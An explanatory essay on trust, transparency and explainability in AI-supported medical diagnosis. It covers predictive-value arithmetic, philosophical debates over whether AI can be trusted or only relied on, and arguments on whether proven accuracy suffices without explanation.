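# Trust and Transparency in AI-Supported Medical Diagnosis

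## What is AI decision support, and what do trust and transparency mean here?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. In 1971 the University of Leeds began using a program that suggested causes of abdominal pain, and its developers reported a correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the clinicians. Early programs mostly ran on rules or probabilities that people had entered, so a doctor who doubted an answer could in principle look up the rule or probability behind it. Newer systems mostly use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to many past cases without anyone writing the rules, and often nobody can say afterwards what rules the model follows.

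That change is why so much writing about medical AI focuses on trust and transparency. Both words have several meanings, and people who disagree about them are often talking about different things.

### Three kinds of system

An image classifier estimates the probability that an image shows a particular finding. In breast screening, for instance, the software marks any area of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that may be cancer and attaches a score. The radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

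Medical AI is most established in imaging. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) put the number of imaging tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices at 1,039, nearly 80% of the total. That list shows which tools can be sold, not how widely they are used, and the best figures on use are British. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help radiologists pick out features of interest on scans. The clinical director of every department answered, so the figures have no sampling error, but a department can count as a user however few of its scans go through the software. For mammography, *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations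 in practice*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer.

A risk score estimates the probability of an event from entries in the health record, such as age, pulse and blood results, rather than from an image. Hospitals commonly use risk scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates the score as new results come in and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive models built into their electronic records. The share was 86% among hospitals belonging to a larger group and 37% among independent ones. Some of this use was for billing and scheduling, but 92% of the hospitals with such models, or roughly two-thirds of all US hospitals, used them to predict how inpatients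 would fare.

The newest kind of system is the large language model, a network trained to continue text. A doctor types in the symptoms, history and test results and gets back a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. All eight doctors and trainees who spoke to CNN regularly used medical chatbots. One said the list was most accurate when she entered all the information she had, including lab results and imaging findings. A fourth-year medical student used chatbots to suggest what an unfamiliar case might be.

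Clinicians have adopted these models very quickly. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a paper published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Only 13.9% of queries were about diagnosis, far fewer than were about treatment. But clinicians in the study sent 270 million queries over that period, so roughly 37 million were about diagnosis.

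Doctors themselves report more modest use of AI for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of US physicians said they used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. The gap may partly reflect how doctors classify their use, since a doctor who asks a chatbot what the literature links with a rash and a low platelet count could choose either category. The survey's headline figure, that 81% use AI, is inflated because it combines the 72% who used at least one application with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice had.

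### From a scan to a probability

A digital mammogram is a grid of several million numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through some simple function; a common one replaces any negative sum with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. At the far end a single number *z* comes out, and a last formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

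*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a *z* of −2.2 gives about 10%.

The weights start out random. In training, a program runs the network on many scans for which doctors already know the answer. It measures how far each *p* is from the truth (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network gives a high *p* to most scans with cancer and a low *p* to most scans without, even though no one has programmed in a description of what a tumour looks like.

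Many traditional risk scores use the same last formula, and the comparison shows what goes missing. Suppose a sepsis score used only age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. With coefficients invented for illustration:

*z* = −6 + 0.04 × age + 0.9 × lactate

A patient of 70 with a lactate of 3 gets *z* = −0.5, or a risk of about 38%. Anyone can see that age added 2.8 to *z* and lactate added 2.7. A doctor who knows that the lactate sample sat too long before the lab tested it can therefore tell how far to discount the result.

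A computer can repeat a deep network's calculation exactly, but the calculation doesn't contain a reason in a form that a radiologist could weigh against her own. A weight in the network's middle layers multiplies the output of a unit that depends on thousands of other weights, so the number means nothing by itself. One unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one pattern may be spread over many units. Something among the millions of parameters may well correspond to "irregular margin", but no single parameter stands for it.

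Language models have the same kind of layers, but their final numbers are probabilities for the next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. None of these numbers is the probability that the patient has lupus. If the answer includes the phrase "80% likely", the model generated the 80 in the same way as the rest of the text, and only testing can show whether diagnoses given that figure are correct about 80% of the time.

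### Complexity and secrecy

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Such a system is popularly called a "black box". The deep network above is opaque because it is complex, but a system can also be opaque because its owner keeps its workings secret.

A model can be opaque because its developer keeps it secret or because it is too complex to interpret. If a company sold the two-variable sepsis formula but kept the coefficients as a trade secret, the hospital could not see how the formula produced its scores, though a contract clause or court order could quickly fix that. Disclosure does not solve the problem for a deep network. Makers of open-weight models publish every weight, but nobody can tell from the weights why a particular patient scored 38%. Commercial deep networks are often both secret and too complex to interpret, which makes it easy for a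 vendor to use complexity that nobody can fix as an excuse for keeping the model secret.

The difference matters in ordinary hospital work. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of a sepsis warning system in which emergency physicians worried that the model gave blood samples too much weight. With a published formula, they could have looked up the coefficient and argued about it. With a secret formula, they would have had to ask the vendor, and with a deep network, even the vendor might have had no simple answer.

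Secrecy is common, partly because hospitals buy much of this software from outside. Among US hospitals with predictive models, four in five use some supplied by the company that makes their record system. Regulation doesn't make everything public either. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for its device list, links to public summaries of safety and effectiveness, but the agency warns that these omit most of what a manufacturer may have submitted. It also warns that the list is incomplete, because it finds devices mainly by searching their public documents for AI-related terms.

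### Four meanings of transparency

Calls for "transparent AI" in medicine can be calls for any of four things.

One is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. The doctor can read the same calculation that produces the answer, as with the two-variable sepsis score.

Another is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. For a scan, this is often a heat map that colours the areas that supposedly influenced the output most. It can also be a second, simpler model that developers fit to the first model's predictions. Sagona and colleagues point out that these simpler models are less accurate than the model they imitate, and that they approximate it rather than show its internal workings. Each method has to be tested to see how good its approximation is. An interpretable model doesn't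 raise this concern, so it is a mistake to use "explainable" for both interpretable models and post hoc explanations.

System transparency is openness about how a system was built, on what data, for whom, and how well it performs. It concerns the product as a whole, whereas a heat map concerns one patient's scan. A black-box system can still be transparent in this sense if a hospital knows, for example, where the training data came from, that the tests left out children, and what share of cancers the software missed. A simple formula can lack system transparency if its developer doesn't disclose such details.

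Disclosure means telling a patient that AI was or will be used in their care. It doesn't have to explain how the software works. Sagona and colleagues note that patients may never realise an algorithm influenced their diagnosis, while the clinician has to deal with the software directly.

Doctors value some of these much more than others. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, monitoring of products already on the market came second, and new requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. In a separate question, 88% called it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it. Doctors strongly want evidence about the product, but a ranking of what would reassure them can't establish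 what patients are owed.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. Trust means relying willingly and accepting the vulnerability that comes with it. On many accounts, it also means expecting good will or commitment from the one trusted. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trust or reliance deserved.

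Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often do not occur together. A radiologist may rely on software she distrusts because hospital policy requires it, and a patient may trust a system that has never earned it. Writers on medical AI also switch between these concepts. Sagona and colleagues define trust as relying on others in the expectation that they will act competently and in good faith, but when they discuss clinicians and AI, they leave out good faith and require only consistent, reliable results. Under the definitions above, that is reliance with good grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever qualify for more. What counts as good grounds depends partly on arithmetic.

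### How accurate is "90% accurate"?

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. For example, software that flags every scan with a score above 5% instead of 10% will catch more cancers but raise more false alarms.

After a positive result, a patient wants to know how likely she is to be ill, which neither number measures. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true. It depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose 1% of 10,000 women have a cancer, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each (round numbers, not those of any real product).

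| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Software clears the scan | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 flagged women, 90 have cancer. The positive predictive value is 90/1,080, or about 8%. Eleven out of twelve alarms are false, because the healthy women outnumber the sick ones by 99 to 1 and even a tenth of them is a crowd. In general:

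positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the same software were used in a clinic for women who already have a lump, and 20% of them had cancer, the share of flagged women who have cancer would rise to 69%. In the screening group, a cleared scan is very reassuring, since only 10 of the 8,920 women cleared have cancer. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure in this group, because the software gets 90% of the women right, while a program that declared every woman healthy would get 99% right.

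Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Because cancers are rare in screening, developers may train a network on a collection in which half the scans show one. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the network's probabilities will be far too high in a real clinic. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a system useful. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, a program that gives every woman a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those who have cancer from those who don't.

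Any demand for transparency or request for trust raises the question of who needs to know what, and for which decision. A woman with a flagged mammogram would learn nothing from the network's weights, and probably not much from a heat map, but it would help her a great deal to know that eleven out of twelve women in her position don't have cancer. Her radiologist needs information that helps determine whether this particular mark is a false alarm. Before buying the software, the hospital needed to know whether the test figures came from patients like its own.

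## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means relying on their good will, and not just on their habits or their fear of the consequences. The difference shows when things go wrong. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper about clinical reasoning with AI, says that a bridge that collapses has failed, but a colleague who lets us down has betrayed us, because the colleague had made a commitment and could have kept it. We can reasonably resent a betrayal, but if a thermometer gives a wrong reading, it would be odd to resent the thermometer, though we can complain to the shop.

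The difference between trust and reliance matters more in a clinic than in most places. A car buyer can read reviews and take a test drive, but a woman with a flagged mammogram can't read the scan herself, and by the time she learns whether the diagnosis was right, it may be too late to treat her. A doctor's good will gives her some protection, because it makes the doctor look again at a result that doesn't fit, even when nobody would find out if they hadn't.

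### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argued that AI could cost patients this protection. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trust is valuable in medicine. It is part of what makes the relationship between a doctor and a vulnerable patient worth having, and patients who trust their doctors are readier to seek care, reveal sensitive information and stick to treatment.
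2. Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. They must have the right motives towards you, or be capable of owing you something.
3. An AI system has no motives and can't owe anyone anything, so people can rely on it but can't trust it.
4. If AI systems come to outperform clinicians at tasks such as diagnosis, clinicians will have a duty to defer to them.
5. When clinicians defer, patients depend on the system's judgment instead of the doctor's.
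6. Patients will therefore have mere reliance where they used to have trust.

Hatherley uses two examples to show that trust takes more than reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at 9am every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again. It would be strange to say that he trusts her. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, relies on Dr Smith, his GP of 15 years, to relieve the pain. Philosophers disagree about what makes Brendan's reliance trust. Russell Hardin's answer is that Brendan believes Dr Smith takes his interests into account because they are Brendan's. Baier and Karen Jones point to Dr Smith's good will, and others say that she ought to help him.

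Software fails all of these tests. Hardin wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests. If software misses a disease and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital, since blaming the software would be pointless.

Hatherley goes too far in claiming that no familiar account of trust allows for trust in AI. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, mention a family of theories that treat trust as a bet on someone's behaviour and so don't separate it from reliance. But such theories can't explain the difference between Stan and Brendan.

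The inference that patients lose trust in a doctor who defers to a machine is weaker. Hatherley accepts that a stethoscope doesn't reduce patients' trust, because the doctor interprets what she hears. But GPs already defer much more than this when they accept a laboratory's report on a blood sample, which they have no way of checking, and their patients still trust them. Brendan trusts Dr Smith to order sensible tests, notice when a result doesn't fit him and tell him the truth, and she could still do all of this if a machine made the diagnosis.

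Still, there must be a point at which too little is left for the doctor to do. Following the physician Eric Cassell, Hatherley counts diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment as three of a clinician's four basic tasks. If software took over all three, Dr Smith would be little more than a messenger. So Hatherley has identified a real risk, but its size depends on how much doctors hand over, and using AI for some diagnoses isn't enough to create it.

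### Trust as reliance without checking

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied that there is a simpler kind of trust, which machines can receive. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, distinguish three forms. Simple trust is relying without monitoring and without any belief about whether the thing is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief. Paradigmatic trust combines the two, and it is justified when the doctor has good grounds for the belief and monitors less because of it. They illustrate this with four doctors:

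| | Checks the AI very little | Checks the AI closely |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds for thinking it trustworthy | A trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its error patterns | A careful doctor who thinks it trustworthy only under supervision |
| Lacks such grounds | An enthusiast impressed by colleagues' remarks or a slick interface | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

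An advantage of this account is that researchers can measure how much a doctor checks, but it doesn't work as a reply to Hatherley. Suppose that Stan, after watching Jane for a month, has good grounds for thinking her reliable and stops checking on her. By this definition he trusts her, yet she has promised him nothing and could not betray him by staying at home. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, similarly objects that if trusting software only means no longer checking it, a doctor has only herself to blame when it is wrong.

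The account fits patients even less well. Ferrario and Loi say that a doctor lacks the justified kind of trust if she wants to supervise the software but isn't free to, because her failure to check has nothing to do with her beliefs. Most patients are always in that position.

Ferrario and Loi respond to this by changing what the patient trusts. In their account, she trusts an "AI-user dyad", the doctor and the software working together, and she can reasonably check the pair less if the doctor checks the software more. This leads to what they call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust medical AI only if it can trust at least some doctors not to trust the AI fully. That seems a good description of what patients need, but it also makes a person central to the patient's trust again, which is much of what Hatherley wanted.

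### Trusting people through a machine

Nickel keeps the moral side of trust. On this account, a clinician trusts an application when she is disposed to let it answer an important question, both because she expects it to do well and because answering that question is its purpose. Nickel calls this giving the application "discretionary authority". The idea comes from law, where discretion is the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance.

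Suppose a doctor used to decide whether a frail patient should have an intervention by looking at the patient and a few pieces of data. Now she mostly goes by a colour-coded risk score, so the software has taken over part of her judgment. The software can't owe her anything, but Nickel argues that the people who designed and installed it took on an obligation to make sure it does the job properly when they invited her to depend on it. She will probably never meet them, and Nickel compares her situation to that of someone in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether that is one person or several.

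Mainz objects to Hatherley that trust doesn't create obligations by itself. That is surely correct, since a stranger doesn't owe you a lift just because you have decided to count on one. Nickel's version avoids this objection because the obligation comes from the invitation to trust. A company that sells software for spotting sepsis invites hospitals to depend on it for that. However, Nickel leaves open whether trust in AI is anything more than trust in the people behind it. If it isn't, Hatherley has little left to disagree with.

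In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues go further and find something like intention in the system itself. They argue that software carries its makers' intentions, so it makes sense to judge it by its reliability, competence and intentions. In the weakest version of this view, we trust a medical AI because we trust the people who develop and regulate it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats this talk of trusting an AI as a metaphor, like saying that you trust your car.

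The stronger version would suit a program made of hand-written rules better than a deep network. A developer intends the network to find cancers, but nobody chose the patterns it uses, so a missed tumour may not reflect anyone's intentions. Intentions are also poor evidence of performance. Nickel points out that good people can produce a bad application, and vice versa.

### Reliance with the law behind it

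*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that asking the public to trust medical AI is a mistake, and possibly a dangerous one. People who trust someone depend on that person's good will. Asking patients to trust the technology companies behind medical AI therefore means asking them to accept that those companies are free to honour or betray their trust, when patients have seen little evidence of good will. The paper favours reliance instead, which needs only predictable behaviour. Contracts, regulation and enforceable accountability can provide that, and they let patients know whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

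Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse GP records for research and other purposes. In 2013 members of the public raised concerns about privacy, the growing role of commerce in healthcare and whether the private partners were committed to the public good. The scheme eventually collapsed, and people often cite it as a lesson in how damaging it is to lose public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues conclude instead that officials had not taken seriously the public's stated reasons for distrust, which better publicity would not have removed.

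This proposal is quite different from trust as Baier defined it. She did not count reliance on someone's "dependably exhibited fear" as trust, and regulated companies follow the rules in large part because they fear fines and lawsuits. A patient protected in this way doesn't need to know whether the company wishes her well, which is a great advantage when she has never heard of it.

But she now has to count on the regulator to inspect products competently and enforce the rules, which she can't check either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill also warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control has its own dangers, since control expresses a lack of trust. Kerasidou and colleagues still expect trust to grow out of accountability that works, but they object to asking for trust before that accountability exists.

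### The chain from patient to regulator

In an AI-supported diagnosis, the patient trusts her doctor, the doctor relies on the software, the hospital relies on the developer, and all of them rely on a regulator to keep bad products off the market. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that opaque models can weaken this chain of trust and reliance, because a doctor needs sufficient reason to believe that a system is trustworthy and opacity undermines her reasons. Defenders of computational reliabilism would answer that a system's good track record is sufficient reason.

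Buhr and colleagues also focus on the link between doctor and software. In their view, trust requires attitudes that make no sense towards AI. A patient can judge whether a doctor is competent and committed to her welfare, and she can ask for the doctor's reasoning and argue with it. With software, the only questions are whether its results are correct, whether it works on new data and how well it has performed in the past. Sometimes neither the doctor nor the patient can answer them. Buhr and colleagues call this a "reliability gap", which the patient's trust in her doctor has to fill.

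How well a doctor can check an AI system's output depends on the task. When software marks suspicious areas on a skin lesion, the dermatologist can examine the same areas herself. When software predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress, nobody can check the prediction until the disease has run its course. With a psychotherapy chatbot, the doctor can judge whether the replies are plausible but not much else, and if the chatbot does badly, the patient is likely to see it as the doctor's failure.

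Part of this contrast is out of date, because language models can generate counterarguments when challenged. However, a chatbot's defence of its diagnosis is just more generated text and may not describe how it arrived at the answer.

The gap is also wider than Buhr and colleagues suggest, and exists even for the skin software. Suppose a dermatologist sees 20 melanomas in a year. A tool that catches 90% of melanomas will miss two on average, and one that catches 80% will miss four. But the worse tool has about a one in five chance of missing two or fewer. So she can't reliably tell from a year of careful use which tool she has, however well she understands it. She needs results from many clinics, which means relying on the people who collected them.

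The chain can break in several places:

- **Patient and doctor:** The patient may believe that her doctor judged the scan when the doctor mostly accepted a score.
- **Doctor and software:** The doctor may slip into automation bias and follow suggestions too readily.
- **Hospital and developer:** The hospital may buy software on the strength of tests on patients unlike its own. The software may also have a second use. Nickel's example is a clinical tool that managers use to compare doctors' performance, and a doctor who doesn't know about that use, and wouldn't accept it, has misplaced her trust.
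- **Regulator and everyone else:** The regulator may clear a product on evidence that outsiders can see only in part.

The regulator, the hospital and the doctor are less independent of one another than they look. If they all rely on the developer's own study, their agreement adds almost nothing to it, and none of them will catch a mistake in it. It is also not enough for everyone involved to be honest. The people interviewed for *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, thought it important to trust those who develop and use the tools, but pointed out that one also has to trust the tools' performance.

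*Trust Over Time*, a 2026 conference abstract, contrasts the trust patients build in their doctors over years with reliance on systems that nobody can continuously reassess. Brendan has known Dr Smith for 15 years, but an update could change her software overnight.

When a link in the chain breaks, the patient will often blame the doctor, who may be the only person in it she has met. This can also damage trust in the health system. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the idea that people's trust in an institution depends on the "flesh-and-blood" people who represent it.

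### Well-placed trust

The sensible aim is to place trust in medical AI well, which sometimes means withholding it, rather than simply to increase it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) quotes O'Neill's observation that being trustworthy is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining trust. Deceivers often win trust, and trustworthy people often fail to. A doctor who follows a false sepsis alert may give a patient unnecessary drugs, and if the doctor ignores a correct alert, the patient may die.

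Attempts to raise trust can easily make it less well placed. Nickel cites a 2018 article for programmers and IT managers in which Siau and Wang advise presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet to help people trust it at first. A friendly appearance doesn't make a system more accurate, so it could raise trust in a bad system as much as in a good one.

Nickel suggests asking four things before trusting an application: what question the clinician is letting it answer, whether there are good reasons for that, whether she has those reasons herself, and whether its authority stays within proper limits. Suppose software predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. A hospital might have good evidence for using it to decide who gets a follow-up phone call, but that evidence wouldn't justify letting it decide who is fit to go home. And if the evidence is in the vendor's files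 and the clinician has never seen it, she may be right to rely on the software only by luck.

### How much is only about words?

Much of this disagreement is about how to define "trust". Hatherley, Nickel, and Ferrario and Loi can all agree that software has no good will, that it ought to be reliable and that people have to answer for it. If Ferrario and Loi wrote "reliance with little monitoring" instead of "trust", their advice to doctors would stay the same. *Beyond the algorithm* describes Ramón Alvarado's compromise, that AI should receive at most "epistemic trust", the kind we give to a source purely as a provider of information. *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* avoids the problem of definition by starting from cases where trust or distrust has clearly gone wrong.

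The choice of words may affect who gets the blame. Hatherley would like the European Union's expert group to talk about "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Ryan worries that talk of trusting AI lets the people who develop and deploy it disown their responsibility. Nickel suspects that any confusion about responsibility comes mostly from the number of people involved in designing, deploying and maintaining these systems. How people assign blame is an empirical question that definitions of trust won't settle.

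The substantive disagreement is about replacing doctors. Mainz thinks we mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. If so, patients would lose little by being diagnosed by a system that was more accurate than any GP and involved no human. If Hatherley is right that trust is worth having for its own sake, they would lose something even though fewer of them would die of missed diagnoses. That is easy to believe of Brendan, whose illness is long and whose relationship with Dr Smith is part of his care, but much harder to believe of a woman who goes for a screening mammogram and will probably never meet the radiologist who reads it.

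## Is proven accuracy enough without an explanation?

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, but a less accurate method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

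Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have sent these patients home, where they would have been in much more danger than other patients.

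The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a simple model like the two-variable sepsis score, because they could read its weights and change the one for asthma by hand.

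Doctors may be justified in relying on a diagnostic system that nobody can explain, because medicine has long relied on unexplained treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped, and it would have been cruel to withhold them until someone could explain why.

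### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, credit London with introducing the double-standard argument, which is that critics demand explanations from AI that they don't demand from the rest of medicine. London's reasoning goes roughly like this:

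1. People expect experts to justify their advice by pointing to causes. A structural engineer, for example, can explain why a bridge needs a thicker beam.
2. Engineers can do this because they know most of what makes a bridge stand or fall. Doctors know much less about what causes disease and why treatments work.
3. Much good medicine therefore rests on evidence that something works, without an account of why. A clinician's hunch about a particular patient can also be as hard to inspect as a neural network.
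4. Medical explanations often turn out to be false, and confidence in them has harmed patients.
5. Patients also come to harm if doctors use a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. It will miss more disease or send more healthy people for tests.
6. So where knowledge of causes is thin, regulators should require evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and restrict it to that task, rather than require an explanation.

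Two grim examples support the fourth step. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer and had to stop early because more of them were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

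London also argued that the model in the asthma case was right about asthmatics if the question is who will probably die given the care that hospitals normally provide. It was wrong only about who would die without that care, which its data couldn't show. Caruana partly agrees. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called a model with the same pattern correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but in need of repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions.

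Developers usually test a model on patients whose records they kept out of the training data, but that would not have exposed the mistake. The asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care, so the dangerous rule that asthma lowers the risk would have passed the test. London would also require a trial in real clinical conditions. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice could have revealed the problem, but some of them might have died first, whereas reading the rule revealed it at no risk to anyone.

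This is a good reason for developers and clinicians to inspect what a model has learned before a hospital uses it, but a much weaker reason to give the doctor an explanation of every prediction.

### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

London's fifth step matters only if systems that people can understand are in fact less accurate. In one set of pneumonia records from the 1990s, they clearly were. The neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.)

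By 2015 the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models had almost closed. Caruana and colleagues used a readable model with a separate curve for each factor, such as age or temperature, and a few charts for pairs of factors. The model adds up the patient's values on these curves and charts. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best opaque method in the comparison. It also roughly matched the old neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data.

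The model also associated asthma with lower risk. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody in the original project had noticed these patterns.

However, these results come from health records, where each entry already means something to a doctor. A mammogram consists of millions of pixels, and a curve showing how the risk of cancer varies with the brightness of one pixel would be useless. Even with health records, the approach gets unwieldy. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital was as accurate as the best opaque one, but it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the few terms that mattered most for one patient, but could hardly review the whole model.

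Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. If *E* is the set of explainable models and *A* is the set of all models, then *E* is part of *A*, so

best accuracy in *E* ≤ best accuracy in *A*

That is true, but the two sides may be equal, and no developer finds the best possible model. A hospital has to choose between existing products, and it can only learn which is more accurate by comparing them.

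A more accurate system doesn't always help patients. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts didn't recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who worked without them. Dispatchers seem to have ignored many of the alerts, and Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have been one reason. But nobody has studied why they ignored them, and the software also gave a relatively high number of false alarms.

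Hatherley and colleagues, in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, make a related argument against London. If clinicians prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, designers have a reason to build interpretable ones, since an accurate tool can't help patients if nobody uses it. But this argument depends on clinicians' preferences, which training might change. The Copenhagen result fits London's position fairly well, because London wanted trials that measure what happens to patients, and the researchers found the problem through such a trial.

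### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis even if nobody can say how the system reached it. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if a reliable process produced the diagnosis, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. People form many ordinary beliefs this way. You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if you have no idea how your eyes work.

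A run of correct answers doesn't prove that a process is reliable, because a bad system can be lucky. A program that guessed at random would get ten yes-or-no diagnoses in a row right about once in a thousand attempts. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for "reliability indicators", and they adopt four from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. Take software that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes:

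| Indicator | What it involves | For the eye software |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions (verification) and with observations of the world (validation) | Engineers check that the program handles test images correctly, and specialists compare its diagnoses of new patients with their own |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result reflects something real or a quirk of the model | Developers darken the photographs, change the camera or retrain the network, and see whether the diagnoses change |
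| History of use | Looking at how well the methods have worked before | The hospital asks how this software and similar products have performed, and what went wrong |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on the judgment of people who know the field | Eye specialists decide what counts as disease, label the training photographs and judge whether the results make sense |

Checking any of these doesn't require following the network's calculation. Durán and Jongsma add that methods for explaining a black box are often opaque too, so a doctor would also need a reason to believe the explanation.

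A bad history can count against a system. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Therac-25, a machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. The developers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and there was no backup mechanism to stop an overdose.

The theory requires more than accuracy. Durán discusses a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Durán argues that the network's AUC of 0.954 does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the study had little connection to accepted knowledge about either. Diagnostic software can have the same fault. If "depression" in the training data means that a doctor once entered the code for depression, even a network that predicts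 the label perfectly has only learned to predict when doctors enter that code.

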